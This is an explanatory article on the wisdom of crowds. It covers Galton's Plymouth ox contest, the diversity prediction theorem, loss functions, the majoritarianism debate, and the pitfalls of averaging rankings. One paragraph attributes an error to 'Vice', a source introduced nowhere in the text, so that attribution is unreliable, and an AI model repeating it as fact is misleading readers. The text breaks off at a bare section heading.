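# The wisdom-of-crowds fallacy: when a group's judgement is defined as the simple average of its members' rankings

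## What is the wisdom of crowds, and what is the fallacy?

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of many people's separate guesses, when combined into a single figure, to be closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. The wisdom-of-crowds fallacy is to infer from this that the average is the group's best judgement on any subject, so that what a group thinks or values is simply the average of its members' ratings or rankings. Psychologists and statisticians have studied the wisdom of crowds for about a century, but the fallacy has no settled name in the literature, and "wisdom-of-crowds fallacy" is only a convenient label.

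### The ox at Plymouth

The standard example comes from a weight-judging competition at a cattle show in Plymouth, which the British statistician Francis Galton (1907) analysed in *Vox Populi*, a short article in the journal *Nature*. Competitors paid sixpence each to guess what a live ox would weigh after it had been slaughtered and "dressed" by the butcher, and the best guesses won prizes. The organisers issued about 800 tickets. Galton discarded 13 as defective or illegible, and the middle guess (the median) of the other 787 was 1207 lb. The dressed ox weighed 1198 lb, so the crowd's figure was 9 lb too high, an error of 0.8 per cent. Half the individual guesses were much further off, falling more than 3.7 per cent below the median or more than 2.4 per cent above it.

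Galton chose the median for a political reason. He argued that if every vote has the same value, the middle estimate is the voice of the people, because a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too low or too high. The mean (the sum of the estimates divided by their number) lets extreme guesses pull the result. Galton wrote in an earlier letter that it gives "cranks" voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". His biographer Karl Pearson quotes the letter in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of the *Life and Letters*.

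A reader, R. H. Hooker, wrote in to ask for the mean, which he estimated from the published table at about 1196 lb. Galton replied on 28 March 1907 that it was 1197 lb. This was closer to the true weight than the median was, but Galton did not remark on this and continued to defend the median. He noted that removing one ticket moves the median by only half a place, but can shift the mean a good deal in a small group.

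In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014), the econometrician Kenneth Wallis went back to Galton's worksheets and found that two of the three published figures were wrong by a pound.

| | As Galton published it | As Wallis corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed weight of the ox | 1198 lb | 1197 lb |
| Median of 787 estimates | 1207 lb | 1208 lb |
| Mean of 787 estimates | 1197 lb | 1197 lb |

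On the corrected figures the median missed by 11 lb and the mean missed by nothing at all.

Later writers have added to the confusion. The journalist James Surowiecki, in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), which popularised the phrase, tells the story with the mean and then quotes Galton's remark that the result was creditable to democratic judgement, which Galton had made about the median. The scholars David Levy and Sandra Peart accused Surowiecki of getting the story wrong because, they said, Galton never calculated a mean. They apologised after he pointed them to the March letter. The blog Overcoming Bias printed the exchange in full in *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?*. Levy and Peart still objected, fairly, that Galton reported the mean when a reader asked for it and never recommended it. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017), a review of methods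 for combining opinions, gives the average as 1198 lb and the true weight as 1197 lb.

Vice's most important error was to tell readers that no one guessed the weight correctly. Wallis found that one competitor did, with a ticket for exactly 1197 lb. So even in this famous case, the mean beat 786 competitors and tied with the winner. Based on the percentiles Galton published, roughly one ticket in nine was closer to the true weight than the median was.

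It is also unclear how many of the entrants were experts. F. H. Perry-Coste wrote to *Nature* that most entrants in such contests were butchers, farmers and others who judged cattle for a living, so Galton had measured expert opinion, a *vox expertorum*. Galton replied that the large number of entrants and the wildly high and low guesses suggested many were amateurs, but admitted that he had no facts to test this.

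### Estimates, ratings and rankings

The ox competition collected estimates, which are guesses at a quantity. People also give ratings, which are scores for an option (seven out of ten for an essay), and rankings, which put several options in order from best to worst. Averaging looks like the same arithmetic for all three kinds of judgement.

"Average" usually means the simple average, which is the arithmetic mean with every member weighted equally. The median is the middle value when the judgements are sorted by size. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* estimates, and it suits guesses that differ more by factors than by amounts. If three people guess 10, 100 and 10,000, the simple average is 3,370, the geometric mean is about 215 and the median is 100. The highest guess almost entirely determines the simple average, so a member who wants a high figure can raise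 it by submitting an absurdly high guess. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) cites both weaknesses, sensitivity to outliers and openness to manipulation, as reasons to prefer the median to the average.

The choice also depends on how the penalty for a mistake grows with the size of the error. If it grows with the square of the error, the best single answer is the mean of one's probability distribution over the possible truths. If it grows in proportion to the error, the best answer is the median of that distribution, as *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* explains.

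Discussions of the wisdom of crowds compare the group's judgement with that of its typical member and that of its best member. The typical member is one picked at random. The best member is the one whose judgement turns out closest to the truth. In Plymouth, nobody could have identified the best ticket until the ox had been butchered and weighed.

### Why errors cancel, and when they do not

Surowiecki lists four conditions for a wise crowd:

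- **Diversity of opinion:** each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of known facts.
- **Independence:** people's opinions do not depend on the opinions of those around them.
- **Decentralisation:** people can specialise and draw on local knowledge.
- **Aggregation:** some mechanism turns the private judgements into a collective decision.

His explanation is that averaging the estimates of a large, diverse and independent group cancels out their errors. This only works if the errors fall on both sides of the truth. Hooker gave an example in his letter to *Nature*. A butcher who buys live cattle has reason to guess low, for safety, and a farmer who sells them has reason to guess high. In a crowd with equal numbers of each, the two habits offset one another. A crowd made up only of butchers would guess low on average, however large it was.

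Each person's estimate can be written as the truth, plus a bias *b* that everyone shares, plus a personal error. Averaging more estimates shrinks the average personal error towards zero but doesn't change *b*. If the personal errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* of them has standard deviation σ/√*n*. The Plymouth guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so the mean of 787 independent and unbiased guesses should typically be within 2 or 3 lb of the truth. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a catalogue of documented effects in judgement, likewise reports that as the crowd grows, the error of the average falls towards the bias of the whole population's beliefs rather than towards zero.

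Errors can also be partly shared, because people read the same newspaper or learned the trade from the same teacher. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that in a majority vote, *n* voters whose errors have a correlation γ are worth only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. The same formula applies to the variance of a simple average. A correlation of 0.1 among the Plymouth competitors' errors would therefore have raised the typical miss from 2 or 3 lb to about 20 lb, and selling more tickets would hardly have reduced it.

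People can be diverse, independent and decentralised and still err in the same direction, so Surowiecki's list is missing a condition that the argument needs. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* cites a study in which people forecast the box-office revenue of films. The crowd's average was too low for every film, and the shortfall seemed to grow with the film's success. The researchers got much better forecasts by raising the averages, but they could do this only because they had earlier films with known revenues from which to measure the bias.

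### From the finding to the fallacy

The fallacy packs several inferences into one, and each can fail without the others.

**From beating most members to beating all of them.** Surowiecki writes in his introduction that groups "are often smarter than the smartest people in them", but a few pages later he concedes that in many cases, perhaps most, a few people do better than the group. His own examples show this. When the finance professor Jack Treynor asked a class of 56 to guess the number of beans in a jar that held 850, the group's estimate was 871, and one student came closer. In an experiment by Kate Gordon, 200 students ranked items by weight, and the group's combined result was better than all but five of the individual ones. The diversity prediction theorem, the guarantee behind these results, covers only the comparison with the typical member. Surowiecki argues that the winners change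 from one jar to the next, so the group comes out ahead over many jars. That may well be right for beans, but it depends on whether anyone can pick out the good judges in advance, which has to be checked for each kind of task.

**From estimating a quantity to ordering options by worth.** The ox had a definite weight regardless of the guesses, which scattered around it. Surowiecki extends the idea to questions that have better and worse answers but no single right one, such as where to build a new public swimming pool. Here it is much less clear what the members' judgements scatter around. One resident may want the pool near the school and another near the bus station because they care about different things, in which case neither has made an error that averaging could cancel.

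Gordon's students ranked objects that had a true order by weight. The difficulty begins when people rank by merit or preference instead. *A Problem in Voting* (D. M. Y. Sommerville, 1910), an early paper on how to combine such rankings, considers electors who each rank the candidates by preference. One method adds up each candidate's positions and places the lowest total first, which gives the same order as averaging the positions. Sommerville called the method plausible but explicitly declined to discuss which solution was best, and the ox competition does not settle that question either.

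**From independent judges to any group.** Galton stressed that neither passion nor oratory had influenced the Plymouth guesses, but in the same article he compared the competitors to voters, who are heavily exposed to both. Surowiecki makes a similar jump when he says that what is demonstrably true of some groups is "potentially true of most, if not all, of them", though he also warns that too much communication can make a group less intelligent. Independence is rare in practice because, as *Collective intelligence through aggregation* explains, people talk to one another, rely on overlapping evidence and live under the same conditions. An experiment in Zurich in 2011 tested how seeing one another's answers affects people's estimates.

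The fourth step differs in kind from the other three because it defines the group's judgement as the average, so the average cannot be wrong. The other steps claim only that the average is close to the group's best judgement. Suppose ten colleagues rate a proposal, nine giving it 5 and one giving it 9. The average is 5.4. If that is by definition what the proposal is worth to the group, any other score is an error. The colleague who gave it 9 is off by 3.6 points, even if she was the only one to read the appendix. She could raise the average by persuading others to change their scores, but none of her arguments would count as evidence that it is too low.

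Galton came close to this fallacy but did not commit it. He defined the voice of the people as the median estimate, and he wrote that a majority condemned every other estimate. But he judged the median's accuracy by comparing it with the measured weight of the carcass, and he reported that the voice of the people was 9 lb too high.

A group may still have good reasons to adopt an averaging rule when there is no way to measure the right answer. Galton wanted juries to settle damages, and committees to settle grants, by taking the median of their members' figures, because he thought each member should have equal authority, as Pearson reports in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. This is an argument about how to decide fairly, so the Plymouth crowd's accuracy in guessing the weight of the ox does not support it.

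## Why does the average beat the typical member but not the best one?

The average beats the typical member because of an algebraic result that holds for any set of estimates, good or bad. The result depends on the members' errors only through their mean, so it doesn't show how the average compares with the best member. It also assumes that the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size, which suits some problems but not others.

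### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their estimates are 98, 130, 140, 70 and 152. The simple average is 118.

| Estimate | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the average (118) |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4 | 400 |
| 130 | 900 | 144 |
| 140 | 1,600 | 484 |
| 70 | 900 | 2,304 |
| 152 | 2,704 | 1,156 |
| Mean of the column | 1,221.6 | 897.6 |

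The average misses the truth by 18, so the collective error is 18², or 324. The average individual error is 1,221.6, the diversity is 897.6, and the difference between them is exactly 324. The same thing happens with every set of estimates, and the diversity prediction theorem is the general statement of it:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

To prove it, write *x* for a member's estimate, *m* for the mean of all the estimates and *t* for the truth. A member's distance from the truth is the distance from the mean plus the mean's own distance from the truth:

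*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)²

Averaging each term over all the members turns the left side into the average individual error. On the right, the average of (*x* − *m*)² is the diversity, and (*m* − *t*)² is the collective error, which is the same for every member. The remaining term averages to zero because the deviations *x* − *m* add up to zero. So the average individual error equals the diversity plus the collective error, and subtracting the diversity from both sides gives the theorem.

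Diversity is an average of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when everyone gives the same estimate. The collective error is therefore smaller than the average individual error whenever at least two members disagree. The identity does not require independent errors, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out, so it also holds for people who have copied one another.

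The social scientist Scott Page named the theorem and made it widely known in 2007. Krogh and Vedelsby had already derived it in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995) for groups of neural networks that all predict the same quantity. They called the diversity term "ambiguity" and proved that the theorem also holds for weighted averages, provided that no weight is negative and the weights add up to one.

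Krogh and Vedelsby were interested in the fact that diversity can be calculated without knowing the truth. Since the collective error cannot be less than zero, the average individual error must be at least as large as the diversity. The five people in the example could have calculated their diversity of 897.6 before anyone knew the answer, and concluded that their guesses were off by something like 30 or more. Low diversity does not imply low error, though, since five people who all guess 150 have no diversity and may all be off by 50.

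### Beating a random member, most members and the best member

In the example, the average has a squared error of 324, far below the expected 1,221.6 for a member picked at random. But the member who said 98 does much better than the average, with a squared error of 4. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), subtitled "much ado about nothing", stresses that the theorem guarantees only that the collective error is never greater than the average individual error.

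The theorem does not guarantee that the average beats most of the members. Suppose the truth is 100, four people say exactly 100 and a fifth says 200. The average is 120, so its squared error is 400. The fifth person's squared error is 10,000 and the others' are zero, so the average individual squared error is 2,000. The theorem holds, even though the average is less accurate than four of the five members. In the ox competition and the bean jar, the average did beat most people, but that was because of how those guesses were spread around the truth.

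If a group's shared bias is strong enough that everyone errs in the same direction, and their estimates differ, the best member always beats the average. The mean then lies further from the truth than the closest estimate does, though the group may have no way of telling whose estimate that is.

### Why more diversity does not always mean less error

Diversity appears in the theorem with a minus sign, but adding diversity doesn't necessarily reduce the collective error. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who uses the theorem in an argument for democracy, has written that one more unit of diversity cuts the collective error by as much as one more unit of average ability. Álvaro Romaniega, in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), calls this a significant mathematical error because it assumes that one term can change while the other stays fixed.

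Landemore's claim is correct as arithmetic, because the identity gives both terms equal weight, but it fails as a prediction of what happens when a group becomes more diverse. If 190 replaces 140 in the five estimates, diversity almost doubles, from 897.6 to 1,737.6. But the new estimate is much further from the truth, so the average individual error more than doubles, to 2,521.6, and the collective error rises from 324 to 784. Romaniega adds that the group's error must eventually fall as its members become more accurate, whereas increasing diversity without limit eventually raises the largest error the group could make.

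A correct version of the claim that diversity improves accuracy compares groups whose members are equally accurate on average. In *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew states as a corollary that if two sets of estimates have the same average individual error, the mean of the more diverse set is more accurate.

Krogh and Vedelsby ran into the same trade-off when they tried to create diversity on purpose. They trained five small neural networks to reproduce a simple wave from 200 examples, withholding a different batch from each so that the networks would disagree more. Withholding examples also tends to make each network less accurate. When they withheld 40 from each, the combined error was the same as when they withheld none. In other set-ups the error went up or down, and they could not say when to expect an improvement.

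### Guesses on both sides of the truth

Squaring errors makes a miss of 20 four times as bad as a miss of 10. For many purposes it is only twice as bad, and the natural measure is then absolute error, the distance from the truth. Under absolute error, averaging two guesses helps only if one is too high and the other too low. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll call this bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006).

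*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) gives an example with two judges and a true value of 100. If the judges say 110 and 120, they are off by 10 and 20, so a randomly chosen judge is off by 15 on average. The average of their answers, 115, is also off by 15, so averaging gains nothing. If the second judge says 80, the individual errors are still 10 and 20, but the average is 95, which is off by 5.

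The diversity prediction theorem gives the same ordering under squared error. Both pairs have an average individual error of 250. The pair on the same side has a diversity of 25 and a collective error of 225, while the bracketing pair has a diversity of 225 and a collective error of 25. The pair on the same side still gains slightly (225 against 250) because averaging shrinks the miss of 20 by as much as it enlarges the miss of 10, and squaring gives the larger miss more weight.

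Herzog and Hertwig also worked out when a person gains from averaging their estimate with another. If both estimates are too high or both are too low, averaging helps only when the other estimate is more accurate. If one is too high and the other too low, averaging helps as long as the other is less than three times as far off. For example, someone who says 110 when the truth is 100 gains from averaging with any estimate between 70 and 110. An estimate of exactly 70 brings the average to 90, which is as far off as 110.

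This range narrows as the first estimate improves, so good judges are less likely to gain from averaging. In the five-person example, the member who said 98 would have gained only from a partner who said between 98 and 106, and the nearest other estimate was 130. For a pair, the average beats both members only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth and the worse one is less than three times as far off as the better one.

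Averaging can improve accuracy even when bracketing is uncommon. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, and the students' first guesses were typically about 130 years out. Two students' guesses bracketed the true date in only 17.6 per cent of cases, but averaging a student's guess with that of a random other student still improved accuracy by 7.1 percentage points. When students simply guessed again, their own two guesses bracketed the date 7.9 per cent of the time, and averaging them gained 0.3 points. Other students had to think of reasons why their first guess might be wrong before guessing again. Their two guesses bracketed the date 13.6 per cent of the time, and averaging them gained 4.1 points, more than half the gain from averaging with another student's guess.

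People tend to underrate the benefit of averaging. In a series of experiments, Larrick and Soll found that many people expected to gain no accuracy by averaging two judges' estimates. Under absolute error, they would be right only if the two estimates never fell on opposite sides of the truth, or "bracketed" it. The mistake became less common when bracketing was more frequent or easier to see.

*Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Fuqua School of Business, describes a classroom demonstration in which Soll asks how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. The answer is $69, the guesses run from $20 to $2,000, and their average is $70. On average, one randomly chosen person's guess is off by $45, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. Going from one person to two improves accuracy as much as going from ten to fifty. Someone may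 guess exactly $69, but Soll notes that it is difficult to know in advance who that will be.

### The choice of loss

A loss function assigns a penalty to each possible error. Squared error and absolute error are both convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never dips below the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the average guess under a convex function is never greater than the average of the members' losses. If the function is strictly convex (its graph has no straight stretches), the average guess has a lower loss than the expected loss of a randomly picked member whenever two members disagree. Absolute error has a straight stretch on each side of the truth, so when all the guesses fall on the same side, the loss of their average equals the average of their losses.

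So the average's advantage over a random member does not depend on squaring. The exact identity in the diversity prediction theorem needs more than convexity. Pettigrew showed that it holds only for error measures called Bregman divergences. Any smooth, strictly convex curve defines one of these measures. The error of an estimate is the gap, at that estimate, between the curve and its tangent at the truth. The curve *x*² gives squared error.

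The curve *x* log *x* gives a different measure, *x* log(*x*/*t*) − *x* + *t*. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people say 50 and 200. With natural logarithms, their errors on this measure are 15.3 and 38.6, which average 27.0. Their mean is 125, with an error of 2.9. The diversity is the average of the same measure taken from each estimate to the mean, which is 24.1, and 27.0 minus 24.1 is 2.9. Absolute error is not a Bregman divergence, and subtracting the diversity from the average error does not give the mean's error. The judges who said 110 and 120 are each 5 from their mean, but the mean's error is 15, the same as their average error.

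Suppose that small misses are nearly as bad as large ones. A search party has two reports of where a missing hiker is, one right and one wrong, and the places are far apart. Searching either place gives an even chance of finding the hiker, but searching the midpoint gives none. The loss rises steeply over the first few hundred metres of error and then flattens out, so it is concave over most of its range, unlike squared error, which is convex. Jensen's inequality is reversed for a concave loss, so the average does worse than a random pick.

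### The dispute over modesty

In 2007 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used this reversal to argue against a popular application of the theorem. The programmer Hal Finney had proposed philosophical majoritarianism, the view that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is "a better and less biased guide to the truth" than one's own judgement (quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *Challenges of Majoritarianism*). Some people used the theorem to support this kind of modesty. They argued that if the average beats the typical member, and people generally overrate themselves, then a person who disagrees with the group should move towards its average.

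Yudkowsky's first complaint was that the theorem is an algebraic identity, true of any numbers. It would hold even if someone used experts' body weights in pounds as forecasts of the price of oil. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a group's forecasts contain any knowledge, or that one ought to defer to them.

He then changed the loss function. A professor tells a class that their answers to a mathematics problem were all wrong in the same direction, without saying which, and that each student will lose marks equal to the square root of their error. Suppose the truth is 100 and three students have answered 101, 104 and 109. They lose 1, 2 and 3 marks, an average of 2. If they all switch to the mean, 104.67, each loses about 2.16 marks, so by the logic of the modesty argument they should now refuse to compromise.

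The condition that everyone missed in the same direction is essential. If two students had answered 91 and 109, each would lose 3 marks but their mean would lose none, because the square-root loss is concave only on each side of the truth separately. The condition is still realistic, since shared bias is common.

Yudkowsky thought it obvious that the students should talk the problem over and look for the mistake, whatever the marking scheme. If so, the benefit of talking cannot come from an identity that depends on the marking scheme, and sharing reasons must differ from averaging answers. Anyone who treated the two as the same would have to tell the students not to listen to one another, and he regarded advice to avoid true information as a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong.

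Hanson replied that majoritarians need not recommend the mean of the estimates for every loss function. On his reading, each person should state how likely they think each possible answer is. The group averages these probability distributions, and each person then picks the answer with the lowest expected loss under the average. He also objected that the students in the story made their estimates before learning how they would be marked and that they had all missed in the same direction, so the average of those estimates left out information they now had.

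The procedure does avoid the bad advice. Suppose we ignore the professor's hint and each student had been certain of their own answer. The combined distribution then gives 101, 104 and 109 a one-third chance each. Under the square-root loss, the best choice is 104, which loses 2 marks, while the mean loses 2.16.

Yudkowsky accepted that this was a fair way to save majoritarianism, but not the argument from the theorem. When people average probabilities, the natural loss is the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The squared-error identity does not apply to this score, although Jensen's inequality does. He also complained that majoritarians' principle gives no guidance in advance if they decide which average to take only after working out the best answer by other means. He thought the real question was whether people can have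 good grounds for believing that they are better than average, and the theorem does not address that.

He was right that the theorem cannot support a general duty to defer. Later work gives a fuller answer on logarithmic scores and on another question in Hanson's *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, whether to take a linear or a geometric average. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden's *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) studies proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters so that their best policy is to report honest probabilities. For a broad class of these rules, it gives a matching way to combine forecasts. The combined forecast improves on a randomly chosen expert whatever happens, and its smallest possible improvement is larger than that of any other forecast. The matching method is the simple average for a squared-error score and the geometric mean of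 the probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, for the logarithmic score.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their penalties under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, are as follows.

| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A forecaster picked at random | 0.399 | 1.498 |
| Simple average, 0.70 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
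| Rescaled geometric mean, 0.75 | 0.288 | 1.386 |

Both combined forecasts beat the random pick whether or not the event happens. The geometric mean gains about 0.11 either way, while the simple average gains 0.29 if the event does not happen but only 0.04 if it does. So a group that has decided to average still has to choose which average to use, and the choice depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

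### What can be said for the simple average

When error is squared, there is a good argument for using the simple average in particular. Pettigrew proved in *Aggregating for accuracy* (2022) that no other way of combining estimates is certain to do better, in expectation, than deferring to a randomly chosen member. For any figure other than the mean, some possible truth makes it worse than a random pick.

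The proof depends on using the mean, as the five estimates show. Their median is 130, and its squared error minus the average individual squared error is 2,078.4 − 24*t*, where *t* is the truth. If the truth is 100, this gap is negative, so the median beats a random pick on average, as the mean does. But the gap is positive whenever *t* is below 86.6. If the truth were 80, the median's squared error would be 2,500, compared with an individual average of 2,341.6 and only 1,444 for the mean. The mean's gap is always minus the diversity, whereas the gap for any other figure changes linearly with the truth and so becomes positive if the truth is far enough in one direction.

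This advantage is real for a group that knows nothing about where the truth might lie, but it matters less if the group knows something. If the five people were certain that the answer was above 90, the median would also be a safe improvement on a random pick. A random pick is a low standard, since nobody with any information about the members would choose an adviser at random.

Pettigrew's more general result partly addresses this. If someone would pick a member at random with unequal probabilities, perhaps because one has a better record, the only method certain to beat that random pick is the weighted average that uses the same probabilities as weights. The simple average's equal weights correspond to having no reason to trust one member more than another.

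Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) use the same comparison to define a wise crowd in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgements has an expected squared error no greater than that of a member picked at random, where some members may be more likely to be picked than others. They treat each judgement as a random quantity with a bias (how far it is out on average), a variance, and a covariance with each of the other judgements (how far the two tend to err together).

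When the truth is a fixed quantity, the crowd's expected squared error is the square of the crowd's bias plus the variance of its average. Page uses a version for the simple average of *n* people:

expected squared error = *B*² + Var/*n* + Cov × (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *B* is the members' average bias, Var is their average variance and Cov is the average covariance between pairs of members. Adding people shrinks only the variance term.

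A simple average always passes Davis-Stober and colleagues' test if every member is equally likely to be picked, but it may fail if skilled members are more likely to be picked. Suppose two judges are unbiased and independent, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 9. Their simple average has an expected squared error of 2.5, against 5 for choosing between them by coin toss. But someone who knows their records and asks the better judge nine times out of ten can expect an error of 1.8, which is lower than the simple average's. A weighted average with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected error of 0.9, slightly lower than the 1 expected from always asking the better judge. Davis-Stober and colleagues prove that there is always some set of weights that makes the crowd wise.

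They also found that the wisest crowd is one whose members' errors are negatively correlated rather than independent, so that when one guesses too high another tends to guess too low. If two unbiased judges each have a variance of 4, their average has a variance of 2 if they are independent, and of 1 if their errors have a correlation of −0.5. A less skilled newcomer who errs differently from everyone else can therefore improve the average more than a better one who errs in the same way. This helps small groups most, because the members of a large group cannot all have strongly negative correlations with one another.

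A wise crowd in this sense can still be badly wrong. In one experiment, researchers manipulated betting information to bias people's sports predictions, and they took the results as a case where crowds fail. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that the crowd did better than individuals in every condition, although its predictions were not particularly accurate.

Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that a weighted average is almost always preferable to relying on the single best member, even when the members are biased. The exception is a task where the group can identify the best member with certainty, such as a puzzle whose answer is obviously right once someone has explained it. A good record doesn't provide that certainty. It shows who tends to be close, and the group can use it to set the weights, but the person with the best record may not be the one who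 says 98 this time.

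## How can averaging rankings throw out the strongest result?

Averaging rankings can replace one member's correct order with a worse one, and it can reject an option that most members ranked first. Averaging estimates has the first problem too, as when one member's estimate of 98 was lost in an average of 118. The problem is worse with rankings because a list of positions contains less information than the judgements behind it.

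### Ranking options that have a correct order

Suppose four objects, from heaviest to lightest, are A, B, C and D. Three judges lift them and rank them by weight. An object's average rank is the mean of the positions the judges give it, and the group's order runs from the lowest average rank to the highest.

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: A B C D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
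| Judge 2: B A D C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge 3: B C A D | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average rank | 2 | 1.33 | 3 | 3.67 | |
| Group's order: B A C D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The group's ranking has one pair in the wrong order, while the judges' own rankings have 1.33 on average. The group does better than two of the three judges, but averaging discards the one ranking with no mistakes. If the aim was to find the heaviest object, the group picks the wrong one.

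The mistakes didn't cancel because judges 2 and 3 both wrongly put B above A. A majority vote between A and B would also have chosen B, by two to one. The fault therefore lies in giving every judge equal weight, and counting equal votes differently would not fix it. A would come first only if judge 1 counted for more than three times as much as each of the others, which makes sense only if the group has some reason to trust that judge.

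When judges make different mistakes, averaging can do better than any of them. If the three rankings had been B A C D, A C B D and A B D C, each would have had one pair in the wrong order. The average ranks would have been 1.33 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 3.67 for D, which puts them in the correct order.

The diversity prediction theorem gives less protection for rankings than for estimates, because it holds for the average ranks but not for the order the group makes from them. A ranking's error is the sum of the squared gaps between each object's position and its true position. In the table, the three judges have errors of 0, 4 and 6, an average of 3.33. The average ranks have an error of 1.56, and the difference of 1.78 is the diversity. But the group needs an order, and turning the average ranks of 1.33, 2, 3 and 3.67 into first, second, third and fourth raises the error to 2.

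This last step can add more error than the averaging removed. Suppose there are only two objects, A is the heavier, and two of the three judges put B first. The average ranks are 1.67 for A and 1.33 for B, with an error of 0.89, while the judges' average error is 1.33. Turning the average ranks into an order puts B ahead of A, which raises the error to 2. The group now does worse than a randomly picked judge would on average, which cannot happen when people average estimates and measure error by its square.

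### Choosing one option from several

Suppose five people are choosing one option. Three rank the options A B C D, and the other two rank them B C D A. The average ranks are 2.2 for A, 1.6 for B, 2.6 for C and 3.6 for D. B wins, although three of the five put A first.

The Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, gives the same result. With four options, first place earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and fourth place 0. B gets 12 points, A gets 9, C gets 7 and D gets 2. Each step down a member's ranking lowers an option's points by one and raises its rank number by one, so the order by points always matches the order by average rank.

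Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet objected that an option should win if it would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. A would beat B, C and D by three votes to two each time. A defender of the Borda count can answer that nobody puts B lower than second, whereas two people put A last. That is a good reason to choose B if the five are picking a restaurant and want everyone to have a tolerable evening, but a weaker one if they are trying to find the best option and the three who rank A first are right.

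Even when there is a best option to find, the right choice depends on how good the judges are. Condorcet modelled each judge as comparing the options two at a time and getting each comparison right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, with only consistent rankings allowed. Suppose every order is equally likely to begin with. If *p* is 0.6, the five rankings make it 51 per cent likely that B is the best option and 42 per cent likely that A is. If *p* is two-thirds, the probabilities are 45 per cent for B and 53 per cent for A, and if *p* is 0.8, they are 25 per cent for B and 75 per cent for A. So B, the average-rank winner, is more likely to be the best option when the judges do little better than chance, but average rank picks B however skilled they are.

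### Options that nobody wants can decide the result

If C and D drop out, the average ranks become 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, and A wins. If C alone comes back, A's average worsens to 1.8, B's stays at 1.6, and B wins again. All five people prefer B to C, and no one has changed their mind about A and B. The winner changes only because two people rank C between B and A, which pushes A down.

This gives power to whoever draws up the shortlist. An interviewer who favours B can add a candidate much like B but slightly worse, and B's supporters will rank the newcomer above A. Voters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If A's three supporters rank the options A D C B instead of A B C D, the averages become 2.2 for A, 2.4 for D, 2.6 for C and 2.8 for B, and A wins. This tactic can backfire, because if they write A C D B, C wins with an average of 2, although it is nobody's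 first choice.

No other formula removes the problem altogether. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all three of these conditions. The group must prefer X to Y whenever every member does. Its order of X and Y must depend only on how the members order X and Y. No single member's ranking may settle every pair regardless of the others. Averaging ranks violates the second condition, as C's return shows. Majority votes on each pair meet all three conditions but do not always produce a ranking. If three people rank the options A B C, B C A and C A B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

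Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. People usually know more than their rankings show, and a group can ask them for that information.

### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Two very different groups could have produced the five rankings above.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group: three members' scores | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
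| First group: two members' scores | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| First group: average score | 5.8 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Second group: three members' scores | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second group: two members' scores | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second group: average score | 7.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

In the first group, everyone likes B and two people detest A. In the second, three people love A and nobody likes B very much. The two groups have the same rankings, so B has the best average rank in both.

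Averaging also discards the judges' confidence. The judge who wrote B A D C may have been sure that B was heavier than A and only guessed the order of C and D, but both comparisons have the same effect on the average.

Averaging rankings can also discard what members know. Suppose the options are companies, and the two people who put A last did so because they had read its accounts and found that it was insolvent. Their rankings place A three places below B, but only because C and D are also on the list. If the list contained only A and B, the same discovery would put A just one place below B, and the insolvent company would win.

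Ratings keep some of the information that rankings lose, because scores of 9 and 8 show a smaller gap than scores of 9 and 1. But a rating scale has a maximum, so it can greatly understate how good an option is.

### When a few successes pay for everything

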